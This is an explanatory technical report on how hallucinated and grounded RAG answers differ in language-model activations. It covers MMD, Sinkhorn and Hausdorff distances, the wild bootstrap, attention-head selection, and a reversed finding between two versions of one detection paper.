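# How hallucinated model outputs differ from grounded outputs in internal activations

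## What are grounded and hallucinated outputs, and what can be observed inside the model?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes which token is likely to come next. Many applications put a source text into the model's input and ask for an answer based on it. In one common set-up, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and places them in the input. Researchers call an answer that contradicts the source or goes beyond it a hallucination. Since about 2023, some have looked for signs of hallucination in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Activations are vectors, so some researchers measure whether the activations for unsupported answers are closer to those for the source text, or further from them, than the activations for supported answers are.

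### Support in the text and truth about the world

Suppose a model receives this passage:

> The town museum opens an exhibition on Marie Curie on 3 May. It runs for six weeks and displays two notebooks that Curie kept in Paris.

The question is what the exhibition displays. Here are three possible answers:

- "Two notebooks that Curie kept in Paris."
- "Six notebooks that Curie kept in Paris."
- "Two notebooks by Curie, who won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry."

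The passage supports the answer with two notebooks and contradicts the answer with six. The Nobel answer is true, but the passage does not support the part about the prizes. Below, "context" means the supplied source text, and "prompt" means the context and question together. A grounded output is an answer whose claims are all supported by the context. A hallucinated output contains at least one claim that the context does not support, even if the claim is true. The "six notebooks" answer and the Nobel answer are therefore both hallucinated. This report is mainly about faithfulness to the context, not factual truth.

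The definition comes from research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it was not supported by the document. Paraphrases and sound inferences did not count. They called an error intrinsic if it misused material from the document and extrinsic if it brought in material from elsewhere. They called an addition that happens to be true a factual hallucination. In their sample of BBC articles, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) applies the distinction to individual names and other entities, and provides these labels for 800 machine-written summaries.

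Researchers disagree about how to treat the Nobel answer. Maynez and colleagues would accept it in a summary if it improved the summary. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) labelled such claims as hallucinations because models often get detailed facts wrong and their stored knowledge goes out of date, but tagged them so that others could exclude them. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) also use "hallucination" for claims that are "not necessarily factually incorrect, only ungrounded".

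A true but unsupported claim usually comes from parametric knowledge, which the model stored in its weights during training. Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, tried to exclude this source by building questions from Wikipedia articles newer than 22 February 2024, so that the tested models could get the answers only from the context.

Every word of the "six notebooks" answer occurs in the passage, whereas the Nobel answer adds several words that do not. There is no obvious reason why the activations for both should lie on the same side of those for the grounded answer. An average over many hallucinated answers will therefore depend on the mix of contradictions and baseless additions. Niu and colleagues report that baseless additions are much more common than contradictions in RAGTruth, especially in question answering.

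### One token on its way through the model

The models in these studies are transformers, the standard design for language models. For each token, such as "Two" at the start of the grounded answer, the model first looks up a vector. In Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta used repeatedly in these studies, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. In the larger Llama-2 13B, it has 5,120 numbers and passes through 40 layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called the hidden state.

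A layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, the only step at which information passes between tokens. A layer has many attention heads, and each head compares the current token with itself and every earlier token, including those of the prompt, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, write the output of one head for token $i$ as

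$$\mathbf{e}_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V\, \mathbf{x}_j ,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ from the layer below, $W_V$ is a matrix that the head learned in training, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The weights for all pairs of tokens form the attention map, a square table with zeros wherever a token would have to look ahead. For "Two", some head might put most of its weight on "two" in the passage. The map would then show where the head looked, and the head's output vector would hold what it fetched.

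The second addition comes from the feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of intermediate values, sets many of them near zero, and combines the rest into a vector of the original size. CH-Wang and colleagues cite evidence that these layers hold much of the model's factual memory, so the information about Nobel Prizes in the example would plausibly be added here. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, and "notebooks" should be among the most probable.

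Different groups of researchers tap this process at different places:

- **Hidden states.** CH-Wang and colleagues read the vectors after the attention step and after the feed-forward step of every layer, and trained a separate probe (a small classifier) on each. Ridder and Schilling took the hidden state at a middle layer and at the last one, for the final token of each sentence.
- **Feed-forward values.** Ridder and Schilling also stored the intermediate values inside the feed-forward layer, which most earlier work had ignored.
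- **Attention maps.** Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, treat the map as a network that ties response tokens to prompt tokens. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), lists several other detectors built on attention maps, among them Lookback Lens and LapEigvals.
- **Attention head outputs.** Oblovatny and colleagues compare the vectors $\mathbf{e}_i$ of the response with those of the prompt. They prefer single heads to whole layers because, in their view, the signal blurs once a layer has mixed all its heads together.

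### Activations from writing and from reading

Ridder and Schilling stored activations while the model wrote its own answer. The alternative is teacher forcing, in which the researcher appends a finished answer to the prompt, runs the whole text through the model and records the activations. The model might not have generated that answer on its own.

When a model wrote the answer itself, recording its hidden states during generation gives the same result as recomputing them later from the text. This is because, as CH-Wang and colleagues note, each hidden state depends only on the prompt and the response up to that token. The two procedures can give different results when someone else wrote the answer. Suppose the model has a 97% chance of starting its reply with "Two", and a researcher makes the reply start with "Six" instead. The activations that follow reflect both an unsupported claim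 and a token the model was very unlikely to choose, so either could explain a difference in activations between the two answers.

CH-Wang and colleagues collected one set of responses written by Llama-2 13B, which they call organic, and a synthetic set in which they planted the errors. In the dialogue part of the synthetic set, they changed the source and left the response alone. For example, a reply that calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the twentieth century is no longer supported when the source describes him as among the least well known. This keeps the wording of the answer fixed, which few other data sets do. Bazarova and colleagues instead tested two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, only on answers that those models had written. They did not use RAGTruth for these models because it contains none of their answers.

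### AUROC

Most of the studies reduce the activations to one number per answer, such as a distance, and test how well it separates hallucinated from grounded answers. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one.

If three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two grounded answers score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one hallucinated and one grounded answer. The hallucinated answer scores higher in every pair except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the score still separates the answers, but in the opposite direction. This would happen if a detector gave higher scores to answers further from the prompt, but hallucinated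 answers were consistently closer to it.

AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks responses, so it needs no cut-off, and always predicting the more common class does not raise it. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 29.1% of the responses contain a hallucination, so a detector that labeled every response grounded would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

### The recurring test sets

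**RAGTruth** comes closest to ordinary use. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama-2), which produced 17,790 responses across three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, describing a business from structured data, and summarizing news. Paid annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields marked the unsupported spans of text. Two annotators labelled each response independently, and they agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of the marked spans. Results tables often call the question-answering part "MS MARCO" and the summaries "CNN/DM", after the sources of the texts. *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on detection in RAG systems, uses an extension of the dataset with answers from Llama-3-8B, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*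 (2026) uses the original.

**SQuAD, CoQA and XSum** were built for other purposes and came without hallucination labels. For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted the answers in the text. For *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), pairs of crowdworkers held conversations about a passage, and each answer is freely worded and comes with a supporting stretch of text. XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by the journalists. Maynez and colleagues later had three annotators mark hallucinations in 2,500 XSum summaries, 500 written by the journalists and the rest by machines.

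In the activation studies, these dataset names usually refer to newer answers. Bazarova and colleagues had each model under test answer the SQuAD and CoQA questions and summarize the XSum articles, and they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the results. For SQuAD and CoQA, they first compared each response with the human answer and counted an exact match as grounded. If a response overlapped little with the human answer and did not contain it, they sent it to GPT-4o and labeled it a hallucination only if GPT-4o agreed. They excluded the responses in between, so the two classes are more clearly separated than the responses a deployed system would face. Three human annotators also labeled about 100 samples per dataset. On the samples where the annotators agreed, GPT-4o matched their label 81% of the time for CoQA and 85% for SQuAD. Oblovatny and colleagues reuse the SQuAD and CoQA answers, which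 are short. RAGTruth's question-answering responses are on average at least fifteen times as long as the CoQA ones.

***HaluEval*** (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT a question, a source text and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer. ChatGPT wrote two candidates and then picked the more convincing one. This produced 30,000 pairs, such as "U.S. Highway 60" (right) and "U.S. Highway 70" (hallucinated). The right answers come from older data sets, and ChatGPT's answers are labeled as hallucinated because it was told to write wrong ones, so nobody annotated the pairs individually. A separate part contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies, each labeled by three people, who found hallucinations in 19.5% of them.

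For **TruthfulQA**, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions, along with true and false reference answers. An outside checker disagreed with their answers on 7% of a sample. The questions come with no context and test truth about the world, so the results can apply to grounding only by analogy.

### The first comparisons of hidden states

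Early work mostly trained classifiers. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell predicted from hidden states whether a statement was true, and CH-Wang and colleagues applied the method to answers with a source text. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024), Duan, Yang and Tam instead examined how far an answer moves the model's state.

They used teacher forcing with finished answers from TruthfulQA and HaluEval. For the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, one input ended in "Nothing happens" and the other in "You grow watermelons in your stomach". They recorded three last-layer hidden states: $s_1$ at the end of the question, $s_2$ at the end of the false answer and $s_3$ at the end of the correct one. From these they computed

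$$\cos(s_1, s_2) - \cos(s_1, s_3),$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive value means that the false answer left the state closer to where the question had put it. Duan and colleagues call this number an awareness score, though it measures a difference of angles and nothing more. The averages were:

| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2-Chat 7B |
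|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, no context | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| HaluEval, question only | 0.044 | 0.085 | −0.162 |
| HaluEval, with Wikipedia text | 0.137 | 0.144 | 0.074 |

Eight of the nine values are positive. Only the bottom row concerns grounding in the sense used here, and in that row all three models moved further for the correct answer than for the made-up one.

Duan and colleagues marked the exception, −0.162, as not significant, but they used a one-sided test, which can detect only values above zero. The test statistic was −23.94, which points to a strong effect in the opposite direction. So for the version of Llama-2 trained for conversation, made-up answers moved the state further when no source text was present, and the sign flipped when the text was included.

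The score also depends on text other than the answer. The researchers kept the answers the same but put an encouraging sentence before the question with the correct answer and a discouraging one before the question with the false answer. This raised the TruthfulQA average for Llama-2 7B from 0.051 to 0.098. Swapping the two sentences lowered it to 0.012.

In a further test on HaluEval, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the question in the upper layers. This changed the final state more for correct answers than for false ones, which suggests that correct answers drew more on the question.

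These results show that the hidden states differ, at least for finished answers that the model did not write. They are weaker evidence about distance from a context, because each answer is represented by a single vector, from its last token at the last layer, and compared with a single vector from the end of the question. The answer's vector is mainly used to predict the next token, so how the answer ends can shift it. A year later, Oblovatny and colleagues compared all the tokens of the response with all the tokens of the prompt.

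## How is the distance between a response and its prompt measured?

At each attention head, a model computes a vector for every token, so a prompt and its response produce two sets of vectors. Suppose the museum passage and its question come to 45 tokens, and the answer "Two notebooks that Curie kept in Paris" comes to 8. The prompt then produces 45 vectors and the response produces 8. In Llama-2 7B, each vector contains 128 numbers. A prompt–response distance reduces the two sets to a single number.

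The simplest way is to average the prompt's token vectors, average the response's token vectors, and measure the distance between the two averages. This ignores how the vectors are arranged around each average. For example, if each vector is a single number, half the prompt tokens could lie at 0 and half at 10, while every response token lies at 5. Both averages are then 5, so the distance between them is zero, even though every response token is 5 away from the nearest prompt token.

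### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed a measure that can detect such differences, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that is larger the more similar two vectors are. For a prompt cloud $P$ and a response cloud $R$, the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,R) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] .$$

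Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the prompt's distribution, $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from the response's, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The first two terms are the average similarity within the prompt and within the response. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. As the distributions move apart, the similarity between them falls and the squared MMD rises.

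The kernel determines which differences between the two distributions the MMD detects. With the ordinary dot product, the MMD is the distance between their means. Gretton and colleagues explain that with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. They illustrate this with a bell curve and a more sharply peaked distribution that have the same mean and variance.

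Oblovatny and colleagues use the Laplace kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert_1/\sigma)$, where $\lVert x-y\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of the two vectors. They set $\sigma$ to the median distance between tokens in the prompt and response combined, so the result is relative to how spread out that text is.

One prompt and one response are only samples, so the three averages have to come from the tokens at hand. With prompt vectors $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and response vectors $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the unbiased estimate is

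$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}_u^2 = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b} k(x_a,x_b) + \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a<b} k(y_a,y_b) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{a,b} k(x_a,y_b) .$$

The first sum covers all pairs of different prompt tokens, the next covers all pairs of different response tokens, and the last covers all pairs with one token from each. The formula leaves out comparisons of a token with itself because a vector is always maximally similar to itself, so including them would make both clouds look tighter than they are. As a result, the estimate can be negative, although a true squared distance cannot. "Unbiased" means correct on average over many independent samples, so when the true value is zero, some estimates must be above zero and others below.

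### A worked example

*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that the MMD with a distance-based kernel is the same quantity as the energy distance, which statisticians had developed separately. In a simple example, each vector is a single number and the kernel is $k(x,y) = -|x-y|$, so similarity is the negative of distance. The prompt tokens lie at 0 and 2.

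For a response with tokens at 1 and 3, the similarity is −2 within the prompt and −2 within the response. The four distances between prompt and response tokens are 1, 3, 1 and 1. They average 1.5, so the last term adds 3. The estimate is −2 − 2 + 3 = −1.

For a response at 5 and 7, the first two terms stay the same, but the distances to the prompt now average 5, so the estimate is −2 − 2 + 10 = 6.

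For response tokens at 1 and 9, the distances to the prompt average 4.5, which contributes 2 × 4.5 = 9 to the estimate. These tokens are 8 apart, so the estimate is −2 − 8 + 9 = −1.

The response with a token at 9 therefore gets the same value as the response right next to the prompt. The distant token is far from both the prompt and its neighbour in the response, and the formula subtracts one distance from the other. This is a risk with short answers. In "Six notebooks that Curie kept in Paris", the error is a single word, and the estimate might not rise even if that word's vector moved a long way.

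Another version of the formula keeps the comparisons of each token with itself. It gives 1, 8 and 4 for the three responses, so it does pick out the distant token. But it is biased upwards, and the bias is larger for short texts.

The advantage over comparing averages can also shrink when vectors have many coordinates. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, proved that the energy distance based on straight-line distance then detects only differences in the averages and in the total variance. A head with 128 coordinates per token and an answer of ten tokens is close to the situation they studied. To fix this, they build the distance from single coordinates or small groups of them. The kernel of Oblovatny and colleagues adds up differences coordinate by coordinate, so it may lose less of the advantage.

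### Euclidean, Hausdorff and Sinkhorn distances

The average Euclidean distance is the mean straight-line distance between prompt tokens and response tokens, taken over all pairs. It corresponds to the last term of the MMD alone and does not correct for the spread of either cloud, so the prompt {0, 2} has an average distance of 1 from an exact copy of itself. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, point out that this average is smallest when one cloud collapses onto the median of the other. A response whose vectors all sit in the middle of the prompt could therefore seem closer than one that reproduces the prompt.

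The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any token in either cloud to the nearest token in the other cloud. A single outlier can therefore determine the value. The outlier may well be in the prompt, because a short answer leaves most of a long passage without a close match. For example, a correct answer to the question about the exhibition need not mention 3 May or the six weeks.

The Sinkhorn divergence comes from optimal transport, which treats each cloud as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to move one pile onto the other. If every response token is the same distance from its counterpart in the prompt, and in the same direction, the transport cost is exactly that distance. The computation is slow, so researchers add a penalty of strength $\varepsilon$ that favours spreading each token's mass over many destinations. With the penalty, even moving a cloud onto itself has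 a cost, and the Sinkhorn divergence subtracts it:

$$S_\varepsilon(P,R) = \mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,R) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P) - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(R,R) .$$

As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, this becomes plain optimal transport. As $\varepsilon$ grows, it approaches half the biased version of the squared MMD with the negative-distance kernel. $\varepsilon$ therefore determines how much the result depends on matching individual tokens.

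The measures give these values for the prompt {0, 2}:

| Response | Squared MMD, unbiased | Squared MMD, biased | Average distance | Optimal transport | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| {5, 7} | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| {1, 9} | −1 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 7 |

Only the Hausdorff distance puts {1, 9} furthest from the prompt, so the choice of measure can change which response counts as further away, even when the activations are the same.

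The measures also differ in how much data they need. According to *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018), the error of optimal transport shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of points (here, tokens) and $d$ is the number of dimensions, while the error of the MMD shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many tokens with the MMD, but would take $2^{128}$ times as many with optimal transport if the vectors used all 128 dimensions of a head. The error of the Sinkhorn divergence shrinks at the same rate as that of the MMD, but with a constant that depends on $\varepsilon$.

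In the June 2025 version of their paper, Oblovatny and colleagues compared the MMD, Sinkhorn, Euclidean and Hausdorff distances as detectors. The later version uses only the MMD, which may not be the best choice. *ASK-NN* (2026) repeats their set-up with a statistic based on which tokens are nearest neighbours, and reports a higher AUROC for it than for the MMD on most combinations of three datasets and two models.

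Some studies of "embedding distance" leave the prompt out of the calculation. Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, extracted keywords from each response, turned them into vectors with BERT, a separate language model, and measured the distances between responses. Their hallucinated answers came from Llama 2, which they asked about events after its training data ended, and their correct answers came from Llama 3, so the difference they found could be a difference between the two models.

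### Why raw values mislead

The estimate is less reliable for short responses. In the data that Oblovatny and colleagues used for Llama-2 7B, responses average 267 tokens in the question-answering part of RAGTruth and 10 in CoQA. Ten tokens form 45 pairs, whereas 267 tokens form 35,511. With few pairs the estimate varies widely, so the most extreme raw values will tend to come from short answers, whether or not they are grounded. Length also causes problems for other measures. Bazarova and colleagues, who work with attention maps, sum one contribution per response token and then divide by the number of tokens.

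Another problem is that the formula for the unbiased estimate assumes independent draws, but each token's vector is computed partly from the tokens before it, and neighbouring tokens tend to have similar vectors. This raises the average similarity within each cloud, which raises the estimate even if both clouds follow the same distribution. Correlated tokens also provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

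A common way to judge whether a raw MMD value is large is to pool all the tokens, split them at random into a fake prompt and a fake response, and recompute the MMD many times. However, shuffling destroys the order of the tokens and therefore the dependence between them. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014) measured the effect in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, using pairs of samples with the same distribution and a test that should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The shuffling test did so in 4.0% of trials with independent samples, but in 68.0% when both samples were sequences with dependence between successive points. Their wild bootstrap reduced the 68.0% to between 6% and 11%, depending on the variant.

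### The wild bootstrap step by step

Oblovatny and colleagues apply the wild bootstrap to each prompt and response, separately for each head:

1. They compute the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD from the actual vectors.
2. They draw one random weight per token, in order, by the rule $W_t = \rho W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh random number from a standard bell curve. Each weight therefore resembles the one before it. This is an autoregressive process. They then subtract the average weight of the prompt from the prompt's weights, and do the same for the response.
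3. They recompute the estimate, this time multiplying each similarity $k(x_i, x_j)$ by the weights of its two tokens. Because the weights are positive and negative at random, a consistent difference between the clouds cancels out. Because neighbouring weights are similar, the dependence between neighbouring tokens partly survives.
4. They repeat this 2,048 times. The results approximate the null distribution, meaning the values one would expect if prompt and response tokens had the same distribution.
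5. They compute the p-value, which is one plus the number of simulated values at least as large as the actual one, divided by 2,049.
6. They use $1-p$ as the score for that head.

If 102 of the 2,048 simulated values are at least as large as the actual one, the p-value is 103/2,049, or about 0.05, and the score is 0.95. If none are, the score is 0.9995, the highest possible. Two responses can both score 0.9995 even if one is much further from its prompt than the other.

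Researchers choose how strongly the weights depend on each other by setting $\ell$ in $\rho = \exp(-1/\ell)$. Oblovatny and colleagues set $\ell = 1$, which gives a correlation of 0.37 between adjacent weights and 0.05 between weights three tokens apart. Chwialkowski and colleagues used $\ell = 20$ in the experiments above, which gives a correlation of 0.95 between adjacent weights. If the dependence in a text extends over whole sentences, $\ell = 1$ will miss most of it.

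Oblovatny and colleagues argue that the p-value makes scores comparable between texts of different lengths, but this is true only if the two clouds have the same distribution. If they differ, a longer response provides more evidence of the same difference, which lowers the p-value and raises the score. A prompt that contains a news article and a response that summarises it will rarely have identical distributions. The score therefore reflects the strength of the evidence for a difference, which depends partly on length.

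The theory behind the method does not fully apply here either. Chwialkowski and colleagues assume that each sequence has the same statistical behaviour throughout and that the two sequences are independent. Response tokens depend on the prompt through attention, so the second assumption fails. The p-value is therefore not a reliable error rate, though $1-p$ may still rank answers usefully.

In practice it helps somewhat. Oblovatny and colleagues compared it with the raw MMD on five datasets and three models, and it gave a higher AUROC in 11 of the 15 cases. The gain was most consistent on the long RAGTruth texts, where it ranged from 0.02 to 0.09. On the short CoQA answers, the raw MMD did better for both Llama models, by 0.06 for the 7B version. The autoregressive weights made less difference. Compared with plain shuffling, they raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.78 for Llama-2 7B on SQuAD,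 but changed it by at most 0.03 in the eight other cases.

### Single heads and whole layers

The same procedure can use the vectors of a whole layer instead of those of a single head. Heads gave a higher AUROC than layers in 10 of 12 comparisons by Oblovatny and colleagues. For Llama-2 7B, the AUROC was 0.78 with heads and 0.55 with layers on SQuAD, but 0.64 and 0.63 on the RAGTruth questions.

Oblovatny and colleagues attribute this to whole layers blurring the signal. When a head copies from the passage, its response vectors should resemble its prompt vectors. But the layer's vector mixes that head's output with everything else the model has added so far, so variation in the rest can hide a shift in one head. The result may also reflect the larger number of heads to choose from. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers and 1,024 heads, and a search through more candidates is more likely to turn up a good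 one.

The search needs labelled examples. Oblovatny and colleagues adapted it from Bazarova and colleagues:

1. For each head, compute the score of every labelled answer.
2. Subtract the average score of the grounded answers from the average score of the hallucinated ones.
3. Rank the heads by this difference, from the largest down.
4. Starting with the top head, add one head at a time, average their scores and compute the AUROC on the labelled answers.
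5. Keep the number of heads that gives the highest AUROC, up to a limit of 6. Bazarova and colleagues allow 10.

Bazarova and colleagues found that 50 labelled answers were enough for their attention-based measure and that even a single head performed well.

With so many candidates, some heads will score well by chance. Even if no head carried any information about grounding, each head's AUROC on 50 hallucinated and 50 grounded answers would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 1,024 heads would reach about 0.69 if they varied independently. A head's AUROC on the answers used to select it is therefore weak evidence that it detects hallucination, and both groups report results on separate test answers. Bazarova and colleagues also found that the same four heads of Mistral-7B, and the same three of Llama-2 7B, were among the best on three datasets, which would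 be very unlikely by chance.

The results also depend on which labelled examples are used to select the heads. Oblovatny and colleagues also selected heads without hallucination labels, using sentence pairs that people had marked for whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. Heads chosen on one collection of these pairs, SNLI, gave Llama-2 13B an AUROC of 0.94 on SQuAD. Heads chosen on a similar collection, MNLI, gave 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

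The ranking in step 3 also places heads higher when hallucinated answers score as further from the prompt than grounded answers, and lower when they score as closer. If hallucinated answers are further from the prompt in the selected heads, that is therefore partly a result of the selection. Checking whether the same is true of the model as a whole requires measuring the heads that the procedure leaves out.

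## Do hallucinated answers stay closer to the prompt or move further from it?

Oblovatny and colleagues, who have measured this most directly, have reported both answers. In June 2025, they reported that hallucinated responses lie closer to their prompts than grounded responses do. A revised version of the same paper, online by February 2026, reports that hallucinated responses lie further away. For Llama-2 7B on SQuAD, the first version gave an AUROC of 0.979 using closeness to the prompt as the sign of hallucination, while the revision gave 0.78 using distance.

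### The June 2025 version: closer

Rodion Oblovatny, Alexandra Bazarova and Alexey Zaytsev wrote the June version under a different title, *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs*. They computed the MMD for each attention head with the kernel $k(x,y) = -\lVert x-y\rVert^q$, which for $q = 1$ is the negative distance from the worked example above. They also offered a trainable version, in which a neural network transforms the vectors before they are compared.

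The hallucination score was the negative of the MMD, so a response closer to its prompt scored higher. The heads were then ranked by the AUROC of this score. The AUROC of 0.979 applies to the selected heads, not the whole model.

The researchers called the result counterintuitive. They suggested that a hallucinating model merely rephrases its prompt, and others have since taken up this explanation.

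### The later version: further away

In the later version, Oblovatny, Alexandra Kuleshova, Konstantin Polev and Zaytsev expected unsupported answers to differ more from the context than supported ones, and they report that their experiments confirmed this. This version has since appeared in *Zapiski Nauchnykh Seminarov POMI*, and St Petersburg University's catalogue lists it under the Russian title *Распознавание галлюцинаций в больших языковых моделях с RAG на основе вероятностных расстояний* (2026).

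The experiments used the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. The results are averages over five random splits of each dataset, with a quarter of the answers held out for testing each time. The table gives the AUROC when a larger distance is taken as the sign of hallucination. The brackets show the numbers of hallucinated and grounded answers in each dataset, which the paper does not list for XSum.

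| | Mistral-7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.93 (311, 389) | 0.78 (357, 235) | 0.94 (314, 436) |
| CoQA | 0.73 (776, 776) | 0.68 (375, 375) | 0.84 (279, 384) |
| RAGTruth, questions | 0.69 (378, 561) | 0.64 (497, 474) | 0.65 (396, 588) |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 0.60 (615, 325) | 0.53 (434, 509) | 0.55 (276, 623) |
| XSum | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All fifteen values are above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The evidence is strong on SQuAD, where responses average 17 to 34 tokens. It is weak on the RAGTruth summaries, which average about 150 tokens and have human labels. There, the values for both Llama models are barely above 0.5 and vary between splits by at least as much as they exceed it.

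On RAGTruth, a simpler baseline that uses only the model's uncertainty about its tokens does about as well as the distance. It scored 0.68, 0.65 and 0.62 for the three models, against 0.69, 0.64 and 0.65 for the distance. On SQuAD the distance was clearly better, with 0.93, 0.78 and 0.94 against 0.75, 0.73 and 0.78. For long answers like those in RAGTruth, the distance may not add much to the information in the model's token probabilities.

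The XSum row above comes from the paper's follow-up experiments because the main XSum results appear to be a copying error. All thirty XSum scores in the main results, covering ten methods and three models, are identical to the SQuAD scores, including the error margins. The distance scores 0.93, 0.78 and 0.94 on XSum in the main results, but 0.59, 0.55 and 0.60 in two of the follow-up experiments. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Yugay and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the attention-map paper described above, lists different baseline scores for the two datasets, which also points to a copying error. The method is therefore weak on one-sentence news summaries, although the main results make it look strong.

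The paper explains the new direction by analogy with natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A response that contradicts the prompt or adds to it resembles a sentence that does not follow. As support, the paper reports that its score, computed from whole layers, correlates strongly with the output of RoBERTa-large-MNLI, a model trained for that task. It also cites the attention-map work of Bazarova and colleagues, which found weaker ties between hallucinated answers and their context.

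### What could have reversed the result

The later version does not mention the June finding or explain the reversal, but the published details narrow down the possible explanations.

Flipping the sign of a score with an AUROC of 0.979 gives an AUROC of 0.021. At least one of the heads, the distance and the data must therefore have changed to produce the later value of 0.78.

The choice of heads did change. The June ranking favoured heads in which a small distance predicted hallucination, and the later one favours heads in which a large distance does. Suppose a model had only three heads:

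- In head A, hallucinated answers are closer to the prompt in 95% of pairs.
- In head B, they are further away in 80% of pairs.
- In head C, there is no difference.

The June rule would select head A, giving an AUROC of 0.95 for "closer", while the later rule would select head B, giving 0.80 for "further". Both results would be correct, but neither would describe the model as a whole.

The high scores are unlikely to be due to chance. Heads that separate the labelled examples only by luck should score about 0.5 on new answers. A quarter of the later SQuAD data for Llama-2 7B is 148 answers. On a test set of that size, uninformative heads would score between about 0.4 and 0.6 in 95% of cases. The score of 0.78 is well outside that range, and 0.979 would be too.

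Llama-2 7B most likely contains heads of both kinds. This is an inference from the tables, since the later version does not report the direction for each head, but some of its other results support the inference. The heads chosen on MNLI sentence pairs did worse than guessing on SQuAD for all three models, with an AUROC of 0.41 for Mistral-7B and 0.40 for Llama-2 7B. In those heads, hallucinated answers tended to be slightly closer to the prompt. In the heads chosen on SNLI, hallucinated answers were clearly further from the prompt for Mistral-7B (0.86) and Llama-2 13B, but hardly further for Llama-2 7B (0.54).

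The results for whole layers suggest that the models also differ. With the best layers instead of the best heads, a larger distance gave an AUROC of 0.83 on SQuAD for Mistral-7B and 0.92 for Llama-2 13B, so the pattern in these two models extends beyond a few unusual heads. For Llama-2 7B, even the best layers reached only 0.55. Heads of opposite kinds could be canceling out in this model, or most of its heads could show no difference.

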